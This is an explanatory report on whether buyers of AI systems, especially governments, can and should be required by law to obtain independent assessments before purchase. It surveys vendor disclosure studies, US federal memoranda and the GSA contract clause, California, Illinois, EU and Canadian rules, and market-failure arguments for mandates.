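# Independent Assessment of AI Systems Before Purchase: What It Can Verify and Whether the Law Should Require It

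## What buyers are told about AI systems, and what an independent assessment is

An independent assessment of an AI system before purchase is a structured examination by a person or organization other than the seller or buyer, meant to inform the decision to buy. The assessor may run test cases through the system, inspect the trained model inside it, or read the seller's development records and interview its staff. Governments, hospitals, banks and employers buy AI systems, and they depend heavily on what the seller tells them. Government buyers are the easiest to study because many of their rules and some of their paperwork are public.

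The vendor of an AI system knows things about it that the buyer does not, such as what data went into it, how it did in tests and where it tends to fail. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) documented this gap through interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, five of which had no capacity to build AI themselves. Vendors did not volunteer basic facts. In one purchase of a chatbot service, the risk that it would give residents wrong information never came up. When officials asked for information such as training data or accuracy figures for separate demographic groups, vendors often refused on grounds of intellectual property.

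Vendors' answers did not always help. A privacy manager said her department would ask a vendor for its R-squared value (a statistic for how closely a model's predictions fit the data) and then not know whether the number was good. Buyers may therefore lack both the facts and the expertise to interpret them. An outside assessor could in principle supply both, but buyers more often send the vendor a form, which is cheaper.

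### What vendors write when buyers ask

US state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition in 2023 to share tools for governing AI, and more than 600 public bodies have joined. Its best-known product is the AI FactSheet, a set of 23 open-ended questions about a system's purpose, training data, testing and oversight. Companies that join the coalition's vendor registry pledge to complete a FactSheet for each AI system they intend to sell to government, and to keep it up to date. The coalition keeps a public, searchable registry of completed forms. The coalition's review mainly checks that the answers are complete, which leaves each agency to judge whether they are accurate.

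Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined how much a buyer could learn from these forms. They gathered 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers independently scored the answers on a three-point scale, from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), and settled their disagreements by discussion. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group.

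Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms earning the top score on intended use. Twenty-two forms earned the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its system on "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned some measure of performance without giving a number. The numbers that vendors did give were hard to interpret. A claim of 90% accuracy in internal testing means little to a reader who cannot see what was in the test. No form earned the top score for performance, and no vendor reported a result on a publicly available dataset, which would have let buyers compare products. One vendor answered the performance question by citing a 70 to 90% cut in the time staff spend writing reports, which a buyer would want to know but which isn't evidence that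 the reports are correct.

These scores measure disclosure, not quality. A vendor that left the performance field vague may have tested its product thoroughly and kept the results private, although a buyer couldn't tell whether it had. Kuehnert and colleagues decline to infer vendors' motives from the text. The scoring also involved judgment about what counts as substantive. But every company in the sample had chosen to take part in a transparency initiative, so vendors in general probably don't disclose much more.

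The interviews partly explain the gaps. Vendors assumed that anything they wrote to a public agency could be released under public records laws and reach a competitor. One described its methods as "our edge" and would not put them on the form. Small companies without legal staff were the most concerned about this. Other vendors were unable to answer because they had built their product on another developer's model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and could not see its training data. Vendors also saw the public registry as a marketplace and wrote for customers. Some customers were content with that, including a city finance specialist who said they did not care how the AI worked, only how it solved the problem.

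Kuehnert and colleagues nevertheless think the forms are worth keeping as a way to open a conversation. If a vendor claims to control bias through mandatory human review, for example, the agency can ask what that review involves. One agency got a frank, imperfect answer from a vendor that trusted the agency not to use the form against it. Ravit Dotan, one of the researchers, wrote in TechBetter's *New research* that agencies should treat such documents as tools for building trust, not for compliance or quality assessment. The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence for the gaps. It rests on what interviewees recalled, and the study did not measure whether agencies that followed up got better information or better systems. The researchers' practical advice is easier to accept. They urge the coalition not to base any quality certification on the forms alone, and they expect that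 good oversight will also need independent audits, pilots or system testing.

### Who does the assessing, and what they produce

Vendors and buyers can mean different things by "independently assessed." *Conformity assessment* (2020), a shared vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, classifies assessments by who carries them out. The organization that provides the product carries out a first-party assessment. Someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser, carries out a second-party assessment. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. Borderline cases depend on control, so a consultant who acts for the vendor and under its control is still doing first-party work, and a laboratory that acts for the buyer on the same terms is doing second-party work.

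AI researchers do not follow this usage consistently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes consultants who contract with the developer as second parties and reserves "third-party" for organizations with no contractual tie to it. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, use "second-party" much as ISO/IEC do, with public procurement as an example, but observe that some people would call a company's hired consultant a third party. The broadest usage, which is also the most common in arguments about purchasing, counts anyone who is neither seller nor buyer as a third party, even a firm that depends on the vendor for its fee. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, treats independence as a matter of degree, which seems more useful than any of the labels. She looks at whether the developer controls which systems the assessor may examine, which questions the assessor may ask,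 and how much of the findings others can see.

The terms for the work are just as loose. "Assessment" is the general term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models, defines evaluation as measuring or characterizing a system, and verification as checking whether a particular claim is true. An audit is more formal. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the auditor gathers evidence to determine how far a product meets specified requirements, which someone has to set before the audit begins. Suppose a city is considering a tool that checks building permit applications. Running 500 old applications through it and counting the errors is an evaluation. Checking the vendor's claim of 90% accuracy is verification. If the city first set a maximum error rate and the assessor then judged the tool against it, that would be a narrow audit.

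Some papers also use the term "assurance." *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an examination of both how a team built and runs a system and what the system produces, repeated over the system's life and meant to improve it. That paper uses "audit" only for a check on outcomes, usually after deployment, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* has auditors examine company practices too. A buyer who receives an "audit report" therefore cannot tell from the title which kind of examination was done. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, sensibly proposed that an audit should at least be able to validate the vendor's claims about performance and limitations, along with its governance controls.

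ISO/IEC use "attestation" for any statement, issued after an assessment, that a product meets the requirements. It is called a certification if a third party issues it and a declaration if the provider does. In purchasing, "attestation" usually means, more narrowly, a vendor's signed statement that it meets a requirement, whether or not an outsider has checked. ISO/IEC note that an attestation does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee, so a buyer who wants to hold the vendor to the result has to write it into the contract.

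### Models, systems and access

A model is the trained program. A system is what the buyer will use: the model together with its instructions, tools, data sources, filters and settings. Two vendors can build on the same model and sell products that behave quite differently. For this reason GovRAMP, a US program that vets cloud services for state and local governments, has vendors list every outside AI model and service in the product on its *AI Self Reporting Addendum*, which also has a field for the product version. Bogen recommends that assessors disclose which version of a system they examined. Without that, a buyer cannot match the report to the product on offer.

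What an assessor can learn about an AI system depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes the main kinds of access.

| Access | What the assessor gets | What the assessor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Run test sets; try by hand to provoke failures |
| White-box | The model's internals, including its weights (the numbers that training sets), and the ability to train it further | Search for failures automatically; study how the model reaches an output; train it further to expose dormant abilities |
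| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results, details of deployment | Check the data and methods; design better-aimed tests |

Grey-box access covers many levels between the first two, such as seeing the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs. A vendor can also let an assessor run any procedure on a model while preventing them from copying it, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate from the others, since an assessor can read a company's records without having access to the model.

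*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because outputs are concrete evidence about the particular system being examined. Casper and colleagues think a rigorous audit needs more. Buyers usually have less access than either paper calls for. A completed FactSheet gives them a small amount of outside-the-box information that nobody has checked. A sales demonstration falls short of black-box access if the vendor chooses the inputs. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied could not use systems behind a vendor's paywall until they signed a contract.

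### Where an assessment can enter a purchase

A formal public purchase begins with market research, when officials find out what is for sale and talk to sales staff. They cannot test every product at this stage, so existing assessments are most useful to them then. Agencies in the FactSheet study used existing certificates, such as SOC 2 reports on a company's security controls, as a rough sign of sound practice, but had nothing comparable for bias or model behavior. In its guide *Questions to ask AI suppliers*, also meant for this stage, the Australian government advises buyers to find out how the supplier tested the product for their type of use and to look for "evidence of testing, not just assurances."

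The buyer then publishes a solicitation, often a request for proposals, describing what it needs. This is its best opportunity to make assessment a condition of bidding, because vendors still want to be chosen. It can name the tests, set the pass mark, and require a trial account or an outside report. Staff then score the proposals. In one city, ten employees marked each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then picked three to give live demonstrations. That would be a good point to run a comparative test, giving the three remaining products the same cases.

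At the contract stage, a buyer that could not test the system earlier can still make payment depend on an acceptance test, or begin with a short pilot that it is free to abandon. The buyer can also secure the right to assess the system later. The GovAI Coalition's model contract terms include a means for agencies to monitor and audit performance. Several of the officials Johnson and colleagues interviewed regretted their contracts once problems appeared, and one city discovered that its contract entitled it to five phone calls of support.

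Assessment after installation comes too late for the original purchase, but it can inform the next decision. When a vendor of gunshot-detection software supplied no performance evaluations, the city's staff devised their own measures and monitored the software. Records like these put a buyer in a much stronger position at renewal, which is also a purchase decision, even if officials often treat it as a formality. Changes during the contract are harder to catch. Vendors add AI features to software that a customer already uses, and six interviewees described struggling to turn such features off. These features had not been assessed before they arrived because nobody had decided to buy them.

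Cities acquire many AI systems without most of these steps. Employees can often buy cheap tools on a purchasing card, sign up for free ones, accept donations, or adopt a contract that another government has negotiated. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI enters city government in these ways. They base this on interviews from December 2023 to June 2024 in a sample that leaned toward large cities, and they did not count purchases, so "most" is an informed impression. If it is roughly right, an assessment requirement that applies only to formal solicitations would miss many systems. A low price also does not mean low risk. One official recalled a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor.

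Three of the seven cities had responded with a separate AI review, which can also cover free and low-cost tools. Virginia ODGA's *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, a form for state agencies, is similarly broad. It covers any system in which an outside party supplies the AI. The official who will own the system leads the assessment, and security, procurement and data staff contribute. Such reviews are second-party assessments. How much they achieve depends on the reviewers' authority. In one city where policy made the review compulsory, an IT director rejected a product after the vendor called basic performance information proprietary. Reviewers elsewhere could not reject products, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

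### Assessment before purchase and assessment before release

Much of the public discussion of AI testing is about whether a developer should release a model. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested new models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. In August 2026, AI Governance Weekly (2026) reported that the White House had finalized a voluntary program of pre-release testing, focused on national-security risks, and had invited Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to join. Such tests examine a general-purpose model for dangers to the public, whereas a buyer wants to know whether a specific product will do a specific job acceptably.

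The first kind of assessment can sometimes take the place of the second. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that shared audits of the leading developers would spare each company and agency from attempting its own, which matters most for buyers with little expertise. This is plausible for questions about the developer or the underlying model, such as how well the company guards its systems against theft. The buyer would need to get the version the auditors examined and see enough of the findings to know what they cover. But a pre-release test of a general model can't measure how often a benefits chatbot built on it misstates a filing deadline. The paper accepts that buyers in high-risk settings will still need assessments of the deployed system, and that a pre-release assessment can soon go out of date.

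The overlap is greater where a regulator clears a product for a stated use. When the US Food and Drug Administration reviews a medical AI tool before it is sold, the agency asks much the same questions a hospital would. But Raji and colleagues (2022) found that the agency had largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks on limited, retrospective data, so a hospital would still have reason to test the tool on its own patients' records.

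A buyer's test before purchase less often replaces a test before release. If a vendor builds a system for a single agency, the agency's test before purchase is in effect also the test before release. But when a product has thousands of customers, one buyer's assessment covers one configuration and one use, and the next buyer can rely on it only to the extent that its own configuration and use are the same.

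## What purchasing rules and laws require today

As of December 2026, most rules on buying AI leave assessment to the buyer or accept the vendor's own documents. When a law requires an outside assessor, the requirement usually applies to the company that makes the AI system, regardless of who buys it. US federal agencies must follow several memoranda and contract terms on AI purchases, but none requires a third party to test how a system behaves before the agency signs a contract.

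### Federal agencies test for themselves, where practicable

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the main federal rule on buying AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), in April 2025. The rule, usually cited as M-25-22, covers contracts that agencies put out to bid from September 30, 2025, and older contracts that they extend after that date. Officials evaluating proposals must test the systems on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" to learn what each can and cannot do. The rule therefore calls for a second-party assessment while the agency can still choose another bidder.

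M-25-22 does not specify what access bidders must give for this test. It asks agencies to consider setting up a test environment on their own networks, and it encourages demonstrations and tests under realistic conditions as early as the market research stage. For instance, an agency with only black-box access could run old benefit claims through each bidder's product and compare the answers with its staff's decisions. But the word "practicable" gives the agency wide discretion, and the testing provision does not require officials who skip the test to record why.

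The rules for testing during the contract are more exact. The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. In an independent evaluation, the agency must use data that it defines, that the vendor cannot see, and that resembles the data in live use as closely as possible. Secrecy matters because a system trained on the test cases will get a misleadingly good score. The vendor must give the agency the access and time it needs.

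M-25-22 also allows an agency to let the vendor do the testing instead, provided that the agency monitors it closely and, if practicable, gets results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. Agencies without data scientists will find this option attractive, but they are also the least able to do the monitoring. "Independent evaluation" in the memorandum means the agency's own testing, which is independent of the vendor but does not involve a third party.

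The rule excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests spelling corrections, although a word processor that an agency buys mainly for its AI functions would probably be covered. It also excludes national security systems, the intelligence agencies and most research. For products it does cover, agencies should consider requiring the vendor to give notice before it adds new AI features. Requiring notice is weaker than a duty to test those features, which the city officials who struggled to switch such features off had lacked.

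A companion OMB memorandum on how agencies use AI, M-25-21, adds a second check for high-impact uses, in which the system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Each agency's chief AI officer must set up an independent review of these uses before an official accepts the risk, but the reviewer need not come from outside the agency. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum risk practices.

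Agencies can be excused from those practices in two ways. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations, but has to recertify the waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The pilot exemption makes sense for a buyer that wants to test a product before committing to it. People whose cases go through the pilot get less protection, although agencies must let them opt out when possible and apply the minimum practices where practicable.

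### What federal vendors have to disclose

A second purchasing memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, relies mainly on documents. It carries out an executive order that requires agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) that meet two principles. An LLM is an AI model that generates text in response to prompts. The first principle, truth-seeking, calls for accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into the model's answers unless the user asks for them.

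Every solicitation for an LLM must ask the vendor for four things:

- the developer's policy on acceptable use;
- model, system or data cards, which are summaries of how the developer trained and tested the product;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the system's built-in instructions, its content filters, and any changes a reseller has made. It can also ask for the vendor's own bias evaluations and the methods behind them. These requests give the agency limited outside-the-box access. OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, so white-box testing is unlikely under this memorandum.

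No outsider has to check any of this material. Hickok (2026), in the online journal *Lawfare*, criticized the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism seems right, because an agency can meet the minimum by collecting a model card, which can have the same gaps as the FactSheets that vendors fill in for cities and states. An agency that buys through a reseller may get even less, since OMB accepts that the information available will depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

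But the contract gives the vendor a reason to be accurate. Agencies should make compliance material to eligibility and payment, and they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. They should also add the new terms to existing LLM contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

M-26-04 leaves the duty to test under M-25-22 in place. An agency buying an LLM-based system covered by both memoranda should read the vendor's documents and also try the product. The memoranda cover different qualities, so a chatbot could satisfy both principles in M-26-04 and still be too slow or unable to handle the agency's forms.

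### The GSA clause and the government's right to run tests

The General Services Administration (GSA) manages contracts through which agencies across the government buy goods and services, so its terms can also apply to other agencies' purchases. It wrote three versions of its AI clause, 552.239-7001, in 2026. The March version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), covered AI in general. In June, GSA (2026) sought comments on a narrower draft about LLMs that process government data. The final clause took effect on October 19 as a class deviation, which departs from GSA's standing regulation for a whole class of contracts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes it as policy until GSA rescinds it or completes formal rulemaking.

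The final clause applies when the government buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and government data passes through it. Such products include chatbots, AI agents and LLM-enabled document tools, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause does not cover AI that a contractor uses only inside its own business. The March draft covered much more, and contractors objected to its breadth.

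Under the clause, the government may run automated assessments of the LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Law Zava, 2026), a technology blogger's advice to private buyers, points out that this right covers the system as deployed and configured, so the government can test the product its staff use. The contractor must use its best efforts to supply the tools and interfaces for these tests.

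But the clause allows the government to test without requiring it to. That right begins only once the contract is in place, so the results can inform a renewal but not the original purchase. The clause also does not require a third-party assessor.

The earlier drafts raised a question of fairness to vendors. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that the June draft allowed unannounced tests on benchmarks that the government could keep secret. The government had to reveal a benchmark only if it cited biased output as the reason for acting against the contractor. It has good reason to hide the test questions, since a vendor could train on them, but much less reason to hide the standard, because a vendor that does not know what counts as bias cannot design a product to avoid it.

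The final wording only partly resolves this. GSA dropped most of its references to "unbiased AI principles" and now asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" toward accurate, objective answers, whereas the June draft told them to "ensure" compliance. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the change and called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Her objection matters for assessment as well as for free speech, because two assessors who read that phrase differently could test the same system and reach opposite results.

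The government can respond to a poor result by suspending use of the LLM, which it may do at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. If the government terminates for cause, the contractor may also owe the cost of taking the system out of service. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists a cap on that liability among the June draft's changes. The final clause sets the cap at 25% of the affected order, so the contractor would owe at most $500,000 on a $2 million order.

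Contractors must also report any material change that makes the outputs more biased or less truthful, or weakens the safety guardrails, to the government within seven calendar days of identifying it. As Law Zava observes, the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may already have been using the altered system for some time. A contractor that rarely tests its product may not identify the change at all.

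Agencies get more notice of planned replacements. Before retiring or replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the successor alongside it for at least 30 days if the successor is a major version, or 15 if it is a minor one. The agency can then run the same cases through both and compare the answers. But many contractors don't control the models they sell. If another company is retiring the model, the contractor need only pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

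The clause gives agencies some records to read alongside the tests. On request, contractors must provide documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", a term that remains only in this provision. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, contractors must provide a summary of the recorded actions, the sources the agent retrieved and the models that handled the work. This summary could help an agency notice that a different model had answered. However, the duty covers only what the system records, and a contractor can rely partly on its subcontractors' attestations to show that they comply.

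### Federal testing outside the purchasing rules

In June 2026, the White House ordered voluntary pre-release testing, which does not require an agency to see the results or replace the agency's own test. The Great American AI Act has circulated in Congress as a discussion draft and has no legal force.

The government uses outside assessors for computer security. FedRAMP, its program for approving cloud services, relies on them, and so does part of the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). In July, however, the Department of War (2026) suspended CMMC's move to its second phase and let buyers accept self-assessments. These programs examine how a company protects data, so a product that gives veterans wrong answers about their pensions can still pass.

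### What California and Illinois now require

Two California laws signed on September 9, 2026 address third-party AI assessors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the state recognizes as qualified to assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

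California's new AI laws regulate who may assess AI systems, but companies can still choose whether to be assessed. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 18, describes the legislation as a framework for certifying independent verification organizations and a set of standards for auditors. The order also asks a state agency to advise him, by November 16, on whether to require independent verification of the safety reports that frontier AI companies file, which implies that SB 813 does not already require it. CBS News' headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, suggests a broader requirement that companies undergo audits.

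Buyers will also have to wait for certified IVOs. Newsom's order gives the agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures for IVOs. It sets a December 1, 2027 deadline for further duties, which appear to be those for the auditor registry. A California agency could then ask bidders for a report from a certified IVO, and the certification would be some evidence of the assessor's competence.

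The order raised the possibility of much stronger requirements. One would place IVO staff inside the laboratories of large frontier developers for periodic audits, which could give the staff far better access than a buyer gets. Another would have IVOs keep checking that a developer's "kill switch" for shutting down a model works. Both proposals concern the public dangers of frontier models, not state purchasing.

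California's Executive Order N-5-26, which Governor Newsom signed on March 30, 2026, relies instead on attestations from companies that want state contracts. According to StateScoop, vendors have to address risks including bias, civil rights violations and harmful content. The attestations alone give the state no independent evidence that the vendors' safeguards work.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year, whether or not the state buys anything. If an agency buys a chatbot built on an audited model, the company that built the chatbot might be too small for the law to cover.

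New York City's rule on automated hiring tools is closer to the buyer's situation because it requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit before using such a tool. The rule covers only these tools and applies mostly to private employers.

### The European Union requires assessment before sale, mostly by the maker

The EU's AI Act takes a product-safety approach. Before a company can sell a high-risk AI system, it must carry out a conformity assessment covering areas including data quality, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. The requirement protects both private and public buyers. For most high-risk systems the maker does the assessment itself, so the resulting CE mark does not necessarily mean that an outsider has checked the system.

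The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control, the provider assesses its own system under a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the law and signs a declaration. No outside body takes part, even for a system that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets welfare benefits.

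Biometrics, such as facial recognition, is the exception. A provider that has fully applied the EU's official technical standards can choose between internal control and a notified body, an outside organization that a member state has designated to do assessments. The provider must use a notified body if the standards do not exist or if it has applied only part of them. For biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

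AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and machinery, goes through the product's existing approval procedure. If that procedure requires a notified body, the notified body also checks the AI requirements. A hospital buying an AI diagnostic device is therefore more likely to get a product that an outside body has assessed than a company buying hiring software.

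Notified bodies that assess biometric systems examine the technical documentation and, where necessary, get full access to the training and testing data. If they are not satisfied with the provider's tests, they must run their own. They can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only if other reasonable means have failed to show whether the system complies. No US purchasing rule goes this far. A notified body must be independent of the provider and cannot have helped to design the system, although the provider normally chooses and pays it.

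None of these high-risk duties applies yet. EU legislators agreed this year to postpone them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the eight listed areas and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, a European buyer that wants an assessment has to arrange or negotiate for one.

From the later date in each case, a substantial modification to a high-risk system will require a new conformity assessment. Public bodies, and some private providers of public services, will also have to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. This assessment by the buyer covers who will be subject to the system and what happens to them if it is wrong, which the system's provider cannot fully judge in advance.

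The EU has a separate arrangement for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the 2025 code of practice agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test these models for serious risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but the Act requires developers to evaluate these models whether or not they sign. Like other pre-release tests, the independent tests check for dangers to the public, such as help with biological weapons.

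The EU offers model contract clauses for purchasing AI, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. The clauses require the supplier to document the system and manage its risks, and they allow the public buyer to audit the supplier's compliance. Buyers can adopt them now, before the high-risk duties apply, but don't have to. Britain has likewise not made assessment compulsory, choosing instead to encourage a market for AI assurance.

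### Canada requires expert review before use

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closer to a general duty of outside review. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them, whether a department builds or buys them. The department first completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels by its likely effect on people's rights, health and economic interests.

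The lowest level requires no peer review. The department must consult at least one qualified expert at the two middle levels and at least two at the highest level. These experts can come from a government institution, a university or a research organization, or be contractors with relevant expertise. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use. It can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

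The review comes before use, which may be well after the purchase. If a department signs the contract before the review, it may discover a serious fault when leaving the contract is expensive. It can avoid this by making the contract depend on the review's outcome, but the peer review rule does not require this. The rule also does not prescribe particular tests, so a reviewer might run the system or mainly read about it.

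When a department licenses proprietary software, the Directive requires the government to keep the right to test it and to authorize outside audits if necessary. This weakens the intellectual-property objection that US cities faced. Publishing the expert's findings also helps, because other departments considering the same product can read them.

### The rules compared

The table covers the main rules that apply to a purchase or to the AI system's developer. "Outside" in the last column means independent of both the vendor and the buyer.

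| Rule | Who assesses | When | Access | Must an outside assessor take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US M-25-22 | The agency; the vendor may run tests during the contract | Before award where practicable, then regularly | Enough to run the agency's tests; no fixed level before award | No |
| US M-25-21, high-impact uses | The agency, with an independent review | Before an official accepts the risk | Not fixed in the review provision | No |
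| US M-26-04, LLMs | The agency, from vendor documents | During the purchase | Outside-the-box, mostly summaries; weights usually excluded | No |
| US GSA clause | The government, if it chooses | During the contract | The deployed system, plus some records | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | IVOs and registered auditors | When someone commissions them | Depends on the engagement | No; the laws set rules for assessors |
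| California N-5-26 | The vendor, by attestation | When seeking a state contract | None for an outsider | No |
| Illinois frontier law | A third-party auditor | Every year | To the developer | Yes, for major frontier developers |
| EU AI Act, biometrics | A notified body or public authority, or the provider if it fully applies the standards | Before sale, from December 2027 | Documents and data; the model as a last resort | Sometimes |
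| EU AI Act, the other seven areas | The provider | Before sale, from December 2027 | Its own records and system | No |
| EU code of practice | The developer and external evaluators | Around a model's release | To the model | Yes for signatories, with exceptions |
| Canada's Directive | One or more qualified experts | Before use | Contract must preserve rights to test and audit | Above the lowest level, but the expert may work for government |

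## The case for requiring independent assessment by law

Supporters of a legal requirement argue that buyers and vendors will otherwise do too little independent assessment, and that other people will suffer as a result. They disagree about what the law should require. Some want outside evaluators to publish reviews of the most powerful models, while the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells would require public bodies to get a licence before using any AI system.

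### Why the market may supply too few assessments

The economist George Akerlof described the basic problem in 1970, using the example of used cars. Only sellers know which cars are "lemons", so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that price too low and stop selling. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and more owners of good cars withdraw.

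Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, worked through the same reasoning for AI systems. A buyer who cannot tell good systems from bad will pay at most

(1 − λ)u_H + λu_L

where λ is the share of bad systems on the market, u_H is what a good system is worth to the buyer, and u_L is what a bad one is worth. In their experiment a good system earned its user an average of 27 coins per decision and a bad one 4.5. A buyer who knew only that 30% of systems were bad would therefore pay up to 20.25 coins, but only 13.5 if 60% were bad. Suppose that a good system costs its vendor 15 coins per decision to supply. The vendor can make a profit when 30% of systems are bad but not when 60% are, so it leaves the market or spends less on quality. Either response raises λ further.

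The researchers then had 330 people make 30 decisions each, about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Those who saw only the systems' names learned little about how common the bad ones were, even though they got feedback after every decision. When they delegated, they picked bad systems about as often as if they had chosen at random.

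Other participants saw a label giving each system's accuracy. Although a third of the bad systems also scored high, the label raised earnings by the equivalent of about 1.2 more correct decisions in every ten when 30% of systems were bad, and 0.8 when 60% were. When 90% were bad, the accuracy label alone made no clear difference, but also showing participants the quality of each system's training data raised earnings by the equivalent of about three more correct decisions in ten.

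This is decent evidence that buyers choose better with reliable information, and that an accuracy score alone can be insufficient. It doesn't show that good AI vendors are leaving the market, because Erlei and colleagues fixed the price and simulated the systems. Their participants were members of the public, who could not question a vendor or run a pilot. The labels were also always true, but in a real market someone would have to check them.

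Voluntary disclosure could solve the problem without a law only if it were cheap and easy to verify. In theory, a good vendor would then publish proof of its quality, and its rivals would have to follow because buyers would assume the worst of any vendor that stayed silent. Economists call this unraveling. In practice, sellers often publish the flattering facts and leave out the rest. The GovAI Coalition's FactSheets show the same pattern.

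Some commenters quoted in NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) doubted that many vendors would pay for outside audits voluntarily. One, Protofect, wrote that companies have few incentives to commission external audits unless the law or their clients demand them. Another expected that any market pressure would favor lax audits.

Cost also discourages buyers from commissioning audits. The US Chamber of Commerce told NTIA that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Suppose one costs $200,000 and would save 100 cities $10,000 each by steering them away from a bad product. It would be worth $1 million to them together, but no city would pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for another to do so. The cities could split the bill if they could agree on the tests and on what to do about cities that read the report without contributing. If the law makes the vendor pay, the vendor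 can spread the cost over its customers at $2,000 each. Sharing one audit saves money only on findings that hold for every customer, such as how the vendor protects data.

*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), a position paper from the European think tank Interface, makes a similar argument about companies that build products on other developers' models. Unlike a carmaker, a startup lacks the leverage to demand certificates from its suppliers and has to accept a large AI developer's terms, often on a "take it or leave it" basis. Assessment would cost the developer little compared with the millions or billions it spends on training a model, but could ruin the small firms downstream if each had to do its own. A town of 20,000 people buying an AI system has no more leverage than the startup.

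### Why supporters don't want to leave testing to the buyer or the vendor

Even a well-informed agency can make a purchase that is bad for other people. For example, a system can save the agency staff time while denying claimants benefits they are entitled to. They didn't choose the vendor, have probably never seen a test result, and can't renegotiate the contract.

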